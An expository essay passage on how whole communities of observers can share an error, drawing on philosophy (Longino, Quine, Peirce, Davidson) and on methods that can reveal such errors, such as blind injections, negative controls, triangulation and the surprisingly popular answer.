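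One of her examples concerns ancient chipped stones. Anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting had driven human evolution interpreted the stones as weapons and tools for butchering animals. Others, who gave women's gathering a central role, suggested that people had used them to prepare plants. Finding more such stones would not have settled the dispute, because each side could fit them into its account.

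Individual scientists often fail to notice their assumptions, so Longino relied on other people to criticize them. She thought a community was objective to the degree that it exposed its assumptions to criticism and changed its views in response. That requires places to publish criticism, shared standards for judging it, a willingness to act on it and equal intellectual authority for everyone qualified to take part. But nobody is likely to question an assumption that the whole community holds, so Longino wanted communities to include people with different points of view.

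The studies of apes and children fit her account well. Leavens and colleagues note that several of the nine appeared in leading journals, so reviewers and editors must have assumed that the differences in upbringing and procedure did not matter. More reviewers with the same assumption would have approved the studies too. But researchers who had raised apes or watched them in the wild often disagreed with it, and including more of them in peer review might have exposed the problem sooner.

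As with visual illusions, diversity helps only when people differ in the relevant respect. Most people rely heavily on sight, and if people everywhere assumed that a fair test should use visible cues, Longino's remedy would not expose that assumption.

Even so, people can learn to question an assumption that comes naturally to them. *Visual Cues Given by Humans Are Not Sufficient for Asian Elephants* (Plotnik, Pokorny and colleagues, 2013) reported that elephants could not use people's visual cues to find hidden food, but could follow familiar spoken commands in a new setting. The researchers suggested that elephants might rely more on smell and hearing than on sight. They could think of this without sharing an elephant's sense of smell because they knew something about how elephants live.

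### Quine and the sense of similarity

If some categories come naturally to everyone, they may have an inborn basis. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) argued in *Natural Kinds* that people have an innate flair for sorting things into kinds. In his example, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle, because the ellipse seems more like the circle. If all things seemed equally similar, the animal could not learn, because it would have no reason to apply its experience to one new thing rather than another.

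Quine applied this idea to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two statements disagree about emeralds first examined after that date, and practically everyone expects those to be green. People agree because green things seem to them to belong together and grue things do not. Examining more emeralds before the date would give them no more reason to choose green over grue.

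In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests that natural selection shaped people's sense of similarity because it helped them make successful predictions. This gives some reason to trust it for everyday matters such as recognising food, but less for questions that did not affect our ancestors' survival. Other species may have a different sense of similarity. *Individuation and holistic processing of faces in rhesus monkeys* found that macaques perceive larger differences between macaque faces than between marmoset faces, whereas a person with no experience of monkeys might find it hard to tell individuals of either species apart.

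Quine argued that science gradually replaces people's inborn sense of similarity with standards that come from theory. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but biologists classify it closer to the kangaroo because the two share a more recent ancestor. Biologists did not need colleagues who saw mice differently, because anatomy and reproduction gave them reasons to overrule appearances. Theory can therefore correct a shared category where Longino's remedy fails, but only once scientists have a theory good enough to replace that category. Quine's argument also does not identify which of today's scientific categories still depend on a human sense of similarity.

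### Crediting animals with too much

Researchers who distrust human categories can make the opposite mistake and credit animals with abilities on weak evidence. After Happy stopped responding to the marks, Plotnik and colleagues suggested that she had lost interest, as apes often do within minutes. They also noted that some researchers consider repeated mark tests on one animal impossible to interpret. Both points are reasonable, but anyone who accepts them can count Happy's success as evidence for self-recognition without counting any of her later failures against it.

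Her one success is also weaker evidence than it looks. Plotnik and colleagues calculated that 12 touches on the marked side and none on the other would occur by chance with a probability of only 0.0008. But the calculation treats each touch as independent, and an elephant with an itch would also touch the same place repeatedly, so 12 touches by one elephant in one session may be little better evidence than a single touch. The researchers also could not check whether Happy would have touched the visible cross with the mirror covered, because her companion might have drawn attention to it first.

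Repeated attempts make an accidental pass more likely. If an animal that does not recognise itself has a 5% chance of appearing to pass any one test, the chance of at least one pass among three such animals, each tested once, is 14%. Plotnik and colleagues marked their elephants at least ten times in all, and with ten tests the chance rises to 40%. Nobody knows the true rate of accidental passes, but at 5%, researchers who tested three animals once each from twenty species that all lacked the ability could expect to credit about three of the species with it.

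Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, list Asian elephants among the species that have shown self-recognition. They then report on four belugas, two of which they gave the mark test. One passed one of the first tests in a series. If a field accepts a single pass as enough for one species, it becomes harder to demand more for the next, and the lenient standard can itself become a shared error. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in 1995 that even the evidence for apes was unconvincing, because the experiments were poorly designed and the effects unreliable. Affection for a species may also influence how people judge the evidence. *Legal Personhood for Animals* warns that the popularity of animals such as elephants can bias research, and itself says that four elephants recognised themselves in the Bronx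 Zoo study, which tested only three.

One safeguard is to apply the same criteria to humans and other animals. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recounts the primatologist Christophe Boesch's objection that scientists required proof of imitation or teaching before crediting apes with culture, but assumed it in humans. His objection does not justify assuming imitation or teaching in apes too. Leavens and colleagues hold humans to the strict standard as well, arguing that a child who passes a test of social understanding may have learned a simple rule, so passing does not prove that the child understands other minds. By the same reasoning, an elephant that touches a painted cross on its head might not recognise itself in a mirror.

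Better controls would also help. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, note that most mark tests have used very few animals and many have had no control condition. They carried out 135 tests on 51 wild baboons, using a laser dot instead of paint. A useful control is a mark the animal can see without a mirror. If the animal ignores that mark too, its failure in front of the mirror is weak evidence that it can't recognize itself.

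Researchers can also test self-awareness without a mirror. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, had elephants stand on a mat and hand over a stick tied to it. The elephants could not pass the stick forward until they stepped off the mat, and they stepped off significantly more often than in control trials where they did not need to. This suggests that elephants understand when their own weight is in the way. The task tests one kind of self-awareness without requiring elephants to be interested in a paint mark on their bodies, though it does not show that they recognise themselves in a mirror.

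## Whether an error that everyone shares is still an error

In many of the cases so far, somebody eventually found the shared error, for example by photographing Mars from spacecraft or recording the colours of feathers with instruments. But suppose all humans shared an error that nobody could ever separate from the truth. People could call the truth and the error together "the truth" without ever making a false prediction or spoiling a plan, which raises the question of what the word "error" would still mean.

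The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave this objection its best support in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He argued that our idea of a thing is our idea of its effects, so two claims that agree about every possible effect differ only in words. His example was the dispute between Catholics and Protestants over whether the wine in the sacrament becomes blood. He thought that if both sides expect it to look, taste and behave like wine in every test, they have nothing to disagree about. By the same reasoning, the claim that all people misjudge a certain length, in a way that no ruler or consequence could ever reveal, adds nothing to what everyone already believes.

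### Peirce and the end of inquiry

In the same essay, Peirce defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is bound to reach in the end. Under this definition, a belief that everyone holds can still be false. Peirce allowed that human perversity might make everybody accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasted, but he held that another species that investigated after our extinction would eventually reach the true opinion.

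Peirce expected agreement to come from different methods. One investigator might work out the speed of light from the transits of Venus and the apparent shifts of the stars, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others from laboratory apparatus or electrical measurements. Their results might differ at first but would converge as each improved their method. In a manuscript, he added that the final conclusion depends entirely on observations, and that no argument can reveal a wholly new fact without new evidence. A thousand more astronomers with similar telescopes might have agreed about the canals of Mars without ending the inquiry, because other ways of observing the planet remained untried.

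This definition of truth has trouble with questions that nobody will ever answer, such as what was in a lost book. Peirce replied that it is "unphilosophical" to suppose that any clear question would stay unanswered if people investigated for long enough. He pointed out that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. This example is a good reason to keep investigating, but it does not prove that investigators would answer every question.

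The definition also depends on what would happen if inquiry continued. Yet Peirce wrote in the same essay that if a diamond formed inside a cotton cushion and burned up before anything touched it, people could call it soft without saying anything false. He thought that what would have happened under pressure was not a question of fact. If so, it is hard to see how it could be a fact that another species would correct our mistakes. Peirce retracted the remark about the diamond in 1905 and accepted that there are facts about what would happen.

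With that correction, Peirce's view supports the objection only if no instrument, later method or other species could ever reveal the error. Present agreement cannot show that an error could never be revealed. Before Mariner 4, astronomers who believed in the Martian canals could not know which instruments their successors would build.

### Davidson on why beliefs cannot be mostly false

In *The Emergence of Thought*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson traced the idea of error to our dealings with other people. Two creatures that live together learn to connect each other's reactions with things in the world, as some monkeys connect an alarm call with an eagle. Sometimes the call comes when there is no eagle, and such mismatches make possible the idea that somebody got it wrong. Davidson wrote that the others may be wrong too, and that consensus does not define truth, so he did not rule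 out a mistake that never causes a mismatch.

He did argue, in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. He imagined an interpreter who at first knows neither what a speaker's words mean nor what the speaker believes. Thorpe (2017), in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, gives the example of a speaker who usually says "lá se vai um gato" when there is a cat around. The interpreter can't work out the meaning without knowing the belief, or the belief without knowing the meaning. The interpreter therefore starts by assuming that the speaker is usually right, and so that the sentence is about a cat. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Later, the interpreter may decide that the speaker sometimes mistakes a small dog for a cat. But if the speaker seemed to be wrong nearly every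 time, the interpreter would have no reason to think that the sentence was about cats.

The philosopher Barry Stroud objected that the principle of charity guarantees only that the speaker and the interpreter agree. Thorpe illustrates this with two brains in vats, wired together so that they have the same hallucination. Each could make sense of the other, but both would be wrong about almost everything. Davidson had asked readers to imagine an interpreter who knows everything about the world. This interpreter, using the same method, would find that the speaker mostly agrees with him, so the speaker's beliefs must be mostly true. Kirk Ludwig replied that we could equally imagine an interpreter who is wrong about nearly everything, and conclude that the speaker is too. Davidson later regretted mentioning the all-knowing interpreter, according to Pritchard's *Davidson and Radical Skepticism*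 (2013).

Davidson's better defence is that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. Thorpe adds that an interpreter has to explain what a speaker does in the speaker's actual surroundings, so an interpreter who is badly mistaken about those surroundings has not interpreted the speaker, however well the two agree. If this account of belief is right, it answers Stroud. But it makes the conclusion that most of our beliefs are true less reassuring, because even a brain in a vat might have mostly true beliefs about events in the computer that feeds it. Michael Williams, whom Pritchard quotes, thought that such a brain would still misunderstand its own situation.

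Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it does not show that any particular belief is true. Davidson accepted that people often understand one another on the basis of shared false beliefs, and claimed only that this "cannot be the rule". Someone with 10,000 beliefs could share 500 false ones with the rest of humanity and still be mostly right. People also need many true beliefs to discover a shared error. Evans and Maunder could recognise that the schoolboys' canals were false because they were right about what was on the disc, how far away the boys sat and what the boys had drawn.

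The principle of charity suggests checking what people mean before concluding that they are all mistaken. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson imagined a friend who sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar two-masted sailing boat with its rear mast in a different place. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably sees the mast's position correctly but uses the word "yawl" differently. Similarly, ornithologists who wrote that the males and females of a species look alike may have meant that they look alike to people, which was true. They were mistaken if they drew conclusions from this about how the birds choose mates, which depends on what birds can see.

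### Properties that people's reactions settle

Whether two birds look alike to people depends on how people react to them. Philosophers call such properties response-dependent. A thing has such a property if beings of a certain kind would respond to it in a certain way under certain conditions (Vallentyne 1995, *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*). For example, we might define a joke as funny if people who understand the language would be amused to hear it told properly. If all such people would be amused, it makes little sense to insist that the joke is not really funny, so the objection is right about properties like this.

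Philosophers typically hold that a square surface is square however anyone responds to it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains. Yet people who look carefully in good light nearly always agree on which tiles are square, so a close match between people's reactions and a property does not show that the reactions determine the property. *Response Dependence* makes a similar point about moral wrongness using Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Even if people under ideal conditions would condemn all and only wrong actions, this would not settle whether the actions are wrong because people would condemn them or the other way around.

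People's judgments *constitute* a property if things have it because people would judge that they do. They *estimate* a property if having it doesn't depend on what people would judge. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, people's judgments constitute the fact that one line looks longer, but they only estimate whether it is longer, and measuring the lines with a ruler can show that everyone is wrong.

People can still be wrong about a response-dependent property. *Response-Dependence Theories* describes Philip Pettit's view that something is red if and only if it would look red under favourable conditions. People decide which conditions are favourable by learning to discount those that keep them from picking out the same property. If everyone in a room lit by a red lamp called a white cup red, they would all be mistaken, and they could discover this by looking at the cup in daylight.

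People can also be wrong about what the reactions are. Peirce observed that what somebody dreamt is a fact, regardless of what anyone later thinks they dreamt. Similarly, every critic in a city might predict that audiences will laugh at a play, and they could all be wrong. Even the laughter of twenty people on the first night is only an estimate of how funny everyone else would find the play.

### Hoffman's argument from evolution

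The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks perception does not show even shapes and objects as they are. He compares it to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon helps people use a file that is neither blue nor rectangular. *Objects of consciousness*, which defends this theory, calls a lion a symbol that our species uses, and argues that whatever makes us see one almost surely does not resemble a lion. According to *Interfacing consciousness*, the probability that an apple someone sees exists independently of how anyone observes it is "almost certainly zero".

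Hoffman first relied on simulations with Justin Mark and Brian Marion. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) reports that simulated agents that perceived only payoffs did better than agents that perceived the amount of a resource. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) quotes their relatively cautious conclusion that true perceptions "can be driven to extinction". According to *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a later theorem makes the stronger claim that an animal that uses its senses only to maximise its payoff will always outcompete one that first works out the most likely state of the world.

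Useful perception can serve an animal better than true perception. Suppose an animal chooses between two patches of ground, each equally likely to have any amount of salt from 1 to 8 units. A moderate amount is best for it, so the payoffs for 1 to 8 units are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The animal sees only two shades. If the shades separate low amounts (1 to 4) from high ones (5 to 8), they are accurate but don't help the animal choose, because the average payoff is 2.5 for both. If they instead separate the middle amounts (3 to 6) from the rest, the animal can pick the better shade and average 3.0, although it can no longer tell a little salt from a lot.

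Now suppose that the animal sometimes needs as much salt as it can get, and its payoff is then the number of units.

| What the two shades separate | Average payoff when a moderate amount is best | Average payoff when more is better | Average if both needs are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high amounts | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Middle amounts and the rest | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

The animal that can tell low from high now does better overall. Two critiques cited in *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) object to Hoffman's theory along these lines. Berke and colleagues argued in 2022 that animals with changing goals need accurate perception if their perceptual systems cannot change with those goals, and Martínez offered counterexamples in which usefulness drives perception towards truth. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* argues that animals need an internal model that matches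 the geometry of real space. *Objects of consciousness* prints the objection that perceiving the truth helps when a tiger is charging at you.

Hoffman's side also argues that payoffs rarely follow the structure of the world. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) argue against the view that natural selection shaped perception to show structures that exist independently of observers. *Interfacing consciousness* cites their work for the claim that payoffs do not in general preserve such structures. For example, there are 40,320 ways to assign eight different payoffs to eight amounts of salt, and in only two of them do the payoffs rise or fall steadily with the amount. But payoffs in nature are not random. Seven units of salt will usually do an animal about as much good as eight, so payoffs are likely to follow the structure of the world more closely than random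 ones would.

*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls Hoffman's basic result circular, because it amounts to saying that evolution favours whatever improves fitness. This is too dismissive, since the salt example shows that accuracy and payoff can diverge. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) draws the more defensible conclusion that perception does not always resemble reality, based on separate simulations in which agents cooperated more because they had evolved false beliefs about payoffs.

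The models therefore justify some distrust of perception, but the criticisms justify some trust where perception had to serve many purposes, as it does with the distances and shapes of nearby objects. Neither supports rejecting perception in general. General distrust would not help a researcher, because it would cast as much doubt on the photographs of Mars as on the canals; people used their eyes for both. Unless Hoffman can name an observation that would turn out differently if the apple were really there, Peirce's argument about the wine also applies to his claim.

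### Judging one AI answer

Suppose someone asks an AI system how much paint to buy for two coats on the walls of a room 4 metres by 5 metres and 2.5 metres high. The walls have an area of 45 square metres, ignoring doors and windows. If a litre covers 10 square metres, two coats take 9 litres. The system gives a friendly, well-organised answer of 4.5 litres because it has left out the second coat. All of the hundred users who read the answer like it.

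"Users like it" is true of these hundred people because of how they reacted, and the arithmetic cannot refute it. But the claim must specify which users and when. The same people may like the answer less when they run out of paint after one coat, and their reactions are only an estimate of what a million users would like.

The claim "It is correct" is false, and it was false even when all hundred users approved. Their approval is weak evidence for it, since they may all have overlooked the second coat. Anyone can find the mistake by doing the calculation or painting the room.

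The claim "It is helpful" mixes the two. Users' reactions determine whether the explanation was clear and pleasant to them, but not whether they bought enough paint. A user who rates the answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 has to combine a reaction with a guess about the paint, and the score does not show how much each contributed. A vote for the better of two answers has the same problem. An evaluator who wants to know both can ask users whether the answer was clear and calculate the number of litres separately.

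## Methods that can reveal a shared error

A method can reveal a shared error only if it would give one result if the claim were true and a different result if the claim were false and every observer had been misled. For example, a user who checks the arithmetic can find the missing coat of paint even if a hundred other users liked the answer. Polling another hundred users would not help, because they would probably like the answer whether it was right or wrong.

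Bayes' rule turns this test into a number:

new odds = old odds × P(result | claim true) / P(result | all misled)

If there is a 5% chance that a question misleads everyone, unanimous agreement can raise even odds that a claim is true to at most 19 to 1. Once the odds reach that limit, another observer is as likely to say "yes" when everyone is misled as when the claim is true, so another "yes" does not change the odds. Suppose a different method supports the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when the observers are misled. One positive result from that method multiplies the odds by 9, to 171 to 1, or 99.4% confidence.

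### Planted cases and calibration

LIGO, an American observatory, looks for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. In September 2010 a few members of the team secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate a wave. Their colleagues noticed the signal, spent months analysing it, calculated that noise would produce such an event less than once in 7,000 years, and drafted a paper. In March 2011 the organisers told them that the signal had been planted, a test LIGO calls a blind injection. If the whole team had shared a habit of dismissing real signals as noise, they would have dismissed this one too. In a 2007 exercise, they had noticed a planted signal but had not been confident enough to call it a detection.

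Investigators can plant a signal to test whether observers miss it. They can also secretly remove something an effect depends on, to test whether observers still report the effect. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and many other scientists reported seeing its effects, slight changes in the brightness of a spark or a screen. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and, in the dark, removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays out. Blondlot kept reporting the same pattern, although real rays would have stopped forming it without the prism.

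Investigators can also use planted cases to measure how often the evidence misleads observers, which they cannot learn from the observers' votes alone. But a small set of cases may include no misleading ones. If 5% of questions mislead everyone, a random set of 20 will miss them all 36% of the time. It takes 59 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The method fails when the planted cases differ from the real ones in a way that matters. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed in 1969 to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders, but other laboratories could not confirm it. His critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and found that their analysis picked up the pulses better than his. Weber replied that real waves might not look like those pulses.

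The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied this dispute, described a circle he called the experimenters' regress. Scientists need to know the right result to tell whether a detector works, but they need a working detector to find the right result. According to the encyclopedia article *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, Collins thought that scientists' careers, reputations and other interests partly settle such disputes. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists have rational ways to validate a result, such as checking the apparatus and eliminating possible sources of error. Calibration can break the circle, but only if there are independent grounds to think the test signal resembles the real one. Weber's critics had some grounds for this, and LIGO's team had better ones, because by then physicists could calculate the waves that merging stars should produce.

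### Negative controls

Biologists often repeat an experiment without its active ingredient to check that nothing happens. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (*Negative Controls*, 2010) urged epidemiologists to do something similar by looking for an effect where the supposed cause could not produce one. If they find one, something else must have produced it. Evans and Maunder had done this for eyesight when they showed schoolboys a picture of Mars without canals.

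*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* gives an example from a study of flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people were less likely to go to hospital during the flu season, as expected if the vaccine worked. But the association was virtually the same before the season, when there was little flu to prevent. The most likely explanation is that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

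*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid negative control. The supposed cause must have no effect on it, and the suspected bias must affect it as it affects the main result. Admissions for broken legs meet the first condition, since a flu vaccine cannot prevent a broken leg. They fail the second if people who skip the vaccine have weaker lungs but are no more likely to fall. The control would then show no difference, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that vaccinated and unvaccinated people were equally healthy.

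Even a well-chosen control can mislead. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* points out that two opposite biases can cancel out in the control, hiding both. A control can also pick up a bias that does not affect the main result. Researchers therefore need to know a good deal about where an error might come from before they can interpret the control.

### Correcting results with a measured error

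One negative control can reveal a bias, but a large set of them can measure it. Bots and colleagues describe a method by Schuemie and co-workers, who applied it to two medical questions using 37 and 67 drugs that should have had no effect on the outcome. Any effect that a study appears to find for these drugs is an error. If the errors average *b* and vary from drug to drug with a standard deviation of τ, researchers can judge a new result by calculating

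z = (estimate − b) / √(τ² + s²)

where *s* is the usual standard error, which covers only chance. A *z* beyond about 2 in either direction is the conventional sign of a real effect.

For example, a drug might appear to raise the risk of a disease by about 50%, which is an estimate of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale that epidemiologists use. If the standard error is 0.1, ignoring bias gives a *z* of 4, which would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 studies. But if the negative controls have an average error of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2, *z* falls to 1.1, and errors of a typical size could easily explain the result.

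This calculation assumes that the new drug's error comes from the same distribution as the controls' errors. The controls also measure the error only when the true effect is zero. To test larger effects, researchers can add artificial cases of a disease to the records until a harmless drug appears to double the risk, and check whether their method finds the doubling. They must then assume that the error is the same for the artificial cases as for the original ones.

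The same approach can correct a group of human observers. In the example of the doctors who diagnosed a disease in 14% of patients, the evidence misled them 5% of the time. If researchers learn that rate from planted cases, they can calculate what share of the patients really have the disease:

true share = (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 10%

The total is now right, but about a third of the diagnosed patients are healthy, and the correction does not identify them. The correction also fails if the error depends on something that was the same in all the planted cases, as the Madison observers' error depended on the star's brightness.

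### Instruments and populations with different weaknesses

When no case has a known answer, investigators can compare methods whose errors have different causes. Matarese and McCoy illustrate this in *When “Replicability” is More than Just “Reliability”* with the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding. It is measured in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years).

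The Planck team combined satellite measurements of radiation left over from the early universe with the standard model of cosmology, and got a Hubble constant (the universe's current expansion rate) of 67.4 km/s per megaparsec, with an uncertainty of less than 1%. The SH0ES team measured how far away galaxies are and how fast they are receding, and got 73.2, with an uncertainty of 1.8%. The gap is about 4.2 times the combined uncertainty of the two results. In the 2000s the two methods had seemed to agree because their uncertainties were larger. Repeated checks by SH0ES and others kept supporting the SH0ES value, but they would also have done so if they all shared the same error.

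The disagreement suggests that there is an error but doesn't show where it is. SH0ES measures distances in stages, and an error at one stage carries over into the next. Astronomers measure the nearest stars by parallax, the shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth orbits the Sun. They use those distances to calibrate Cepheids, pulsating stars whose period indicates their true brightness, and then use Cepheids to calibrate exploding stars in distant galaxies.

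A third team, the Carnegie-Chicago Hubble program, kept most of these stages but replaced the Cepheids with red giants at their maximum brightness. If its value had matched that of SH0ES, astronomers could have largely ruled out the Cepheids as the cause and examined Planck or the stages it shared with SH0ES. If it had matched Planck's, they would have suspected the Cepheids. In 2019 the team reported 69.06, between the other two values. This gave astronomers a reason to examine the middle stage but did not establish the cause.

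How different a second method should be depends on its purpose. Agreement between Planck and SH0ES would have been strong evidence because the two have few sources of error in common. SH0ES and Carnegie-Chicago share more, so their agreement would have been weaker evidence, but their disagreement leaves fewer places to look for the error. Matarese and McCoy conclude that neither kind of comparison is better in general.

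Studies of different populations can also have different weaknesses. In Britain, better-off mothers are more likely to breastfeed, so the health of breastfed children may reflect their families' circumstances. In 2011 Marie-Jo Brion and colleagues compared British children with children from Pelotas in Brazil, where breastfeeding had little connection with income. Breastfed children had higher IQ scores in both places, but lower blood pressure only in Britain. If breastfeeding itself lowered blood pressure, the difference should have appeared in Brazil too.

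Epidemiologists call this strategy triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2016) define it in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* as combining approaches with unrelated main biases. They consider it especially convincing when those biases would push the results in opposite directions. If one method can only overestimate an effect and another can only underestimate it, the true effect lies between their results, so when the results are close together, both are close to the true effect. Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith argued in *Nature* in 2018 that replication alone is not enough and that researchers should plan several lines of evidence from the start.

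A new method can also give a different result because it measures something else. In 1993 Frances Rauscher and colleagues reported that listening to Mozart improved people's spatial abilities. When later studies found no improvement, Rauscher objected that they had tested a different kind of spatial ability. *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes the philosopher Uljana Feest's view that such disputes expose hidden assumptions, which researchers can then test.

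The article also describes a calculation in which Brian Earp and David Trafimow multiply the effects of ten failed replications, reducing the odds that a result is true from 50 to 1 down to about one half. But shared errors can produce false negatives as easily as false positives. If all ten teams had used the same unsuitable test, for example, the later failures would have added little evidence.

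### Predicting an outcome

Observers can also test a claim by using it to predict an outcome that does not depend on what they think. Before the 2020 American presidential election, pollsters reached voters by telephone and online and drew their samples in several ways. The vote count then showed that the national polls had overstated Joe Biden's lead by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Reviewers for the American Association for Public Opinion Research found that the polls had erred in the same direction under every method of interviewing and sampling, so comparing telephone polls with online ones would have revealed little of the problem. The reviewers ruled out several causes but could not establish which one was responsible.

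An election is a good test of a poll because the vote count does not depend on how the pollster chose a sample. The test would be weaker if the people who made a prediction also judged whether it had come true.

A correct prediction supports a claim only if misled observers would have predicted something else. For centuries astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well with models that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. They could not have learned whether the Earth moved by making more predictions of the same kind, because a model with the Sun at the centre could give nearly the same positions.

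### The surprisingly popular answer

The methods above all use something from outside the group. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that instead asks the group an extra question. Each person answers yes or no and estimates what percentage of the others will say "yes". The researchers then choose the answer that gets more votes than the average estimate predicted, even if most people voted the other way.

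One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes" because they know it is a large and historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority say "no", probably because they know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outnumbered. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore higher than the actual share, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

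To see why this can work, suppose "yes" would get 60% of the votes if it were wrong and 90% if it were right. People know both percentages but not which case they are in, so they predict something in between, such as 75%. If "yes" then gets 60%, less than they predicted, it is wrong, because it would have gotten 90% if it were right.

The researchers also proved that votes and confidence alone are not enough. The table gives the numbers from their idealised versions of two questions. The second is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

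| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say "no" | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

No formula that uses only the first three rows could get both questions right, because those rows are identical.

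The researchers tested the method on 490 items: state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted a nearly even vote and the method had little chance to overturn the majority. On the 290 items for which people had also stated their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22% fewer errors than a rule that chose the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference could have been due to chance.

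The art results show how the surprisingly popular method corrects a bias. Most paintings are cheap, so professionals who do not recognise one tend to guess low. For a painting worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals had only a 10% chance. The method in effect required about 25% of the votes for a high price instead of 50%, because people expected few votes for a high price.

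The figure for state capitals probably overstates how well the method would do on ordinary questions. Every question was whether a state's largest city is its capital, which misleads people who know only the city's size but is easy for anyone who knows the capital. Prelec and colleagues designed the method for this situation. Their groups were also small, from about a dozen to 51 people.

The method needs a minority who know that the majority is wrong. Ornithologists who could not see ultraviolet light would all have said that two birds were the same colour and predicted that everyone would agree, so neither answer would have been surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the best answer on the available evidence can be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading.

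The method can select a small minority's answer, but only if the predictions are accurate. Suppose that 5 people in 100 know that an answer is wrong. If the other 95 predict a 98% vote for it and the 5 predict 90%, the average prediction is 97.6%. The actual vote is 95%, lower than predicted, so the method selects the minority's answer. If everyone predicts 90% instead, it selects the majority's answer. The method can also select an ill-informed minority's answer if that minority is larger than people expect. The proof rules this out by assuming that people know how often others would give each answer if it were true and if it were false, but real people may not.

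### Does a different method count as replication?

Philosophers disagree about whether a study that uses a different method counts as a replication. Matarese and McCoy say that it does, because different kinds of replication test for different errors. In their view, a direct replication tests reliability, and a conceptual replication, which uses a different method, tests validity.

The philosopher Edouard Machery rejects the second category in *What Is a Replication?* (2020). On his resampling account, every part of an experiment is either fixed or a sample from a larger population. Participants are usually a sample, because researchers want to draw conclusions about people in general. A replication takes a new sample for one or more of the sampled parts, and its only purpose is to test reliability. Machery calls an experiment that changes a fixed part an extension rather than a replication.

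Matarese and McCoy object that if all measurements of the Hubble constant were merely new samples, scientists could pool them. When they pool four decades of results, they get a distribution with a single peak, which looks like a precise answer and hides the disagreement between methods. They admit that Machery would not pool the results either, since he would call the different methods extensions. But they argue that he then faces another problem, because if part of an experiment is fixed, the original conclusion applies only to that version of the part. Changing it tests a different claim and cannot show whether the first was valid.

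Other critics doubt that Machery's account resolves as much as he claims. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021) argue in *Discussion* that it differs little from existing accounts of what replications are for and leaves out a deeper dispute about how science should spend its resources. Matarese calls the account a misleading "semantic shift" in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*.

Much of the dispute is about a word, since both sides want to check validity and think that this takes a different kind of experiment. But the idea of sampling methods matters in practice, because if researchers draw methods at random from a population of methods and average the results, any error common to the whole population remains, just as it does when they average observers. In 2020, for example, pollsters used many methods and still missed in the same direction.

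### How to tell whether methods are independent

The philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust if people could reach it in several independent ways. He also warned in 1981 that robustness can be an illusion. Biologists had built several mathematical models, all of which seemed to show that natural selection rarely acts on whole groups of animals. Michael Wade had found that the models shared assumptions that made this conclusion more likely, such as the assumption that migrants from every group mix together before forming new groups.

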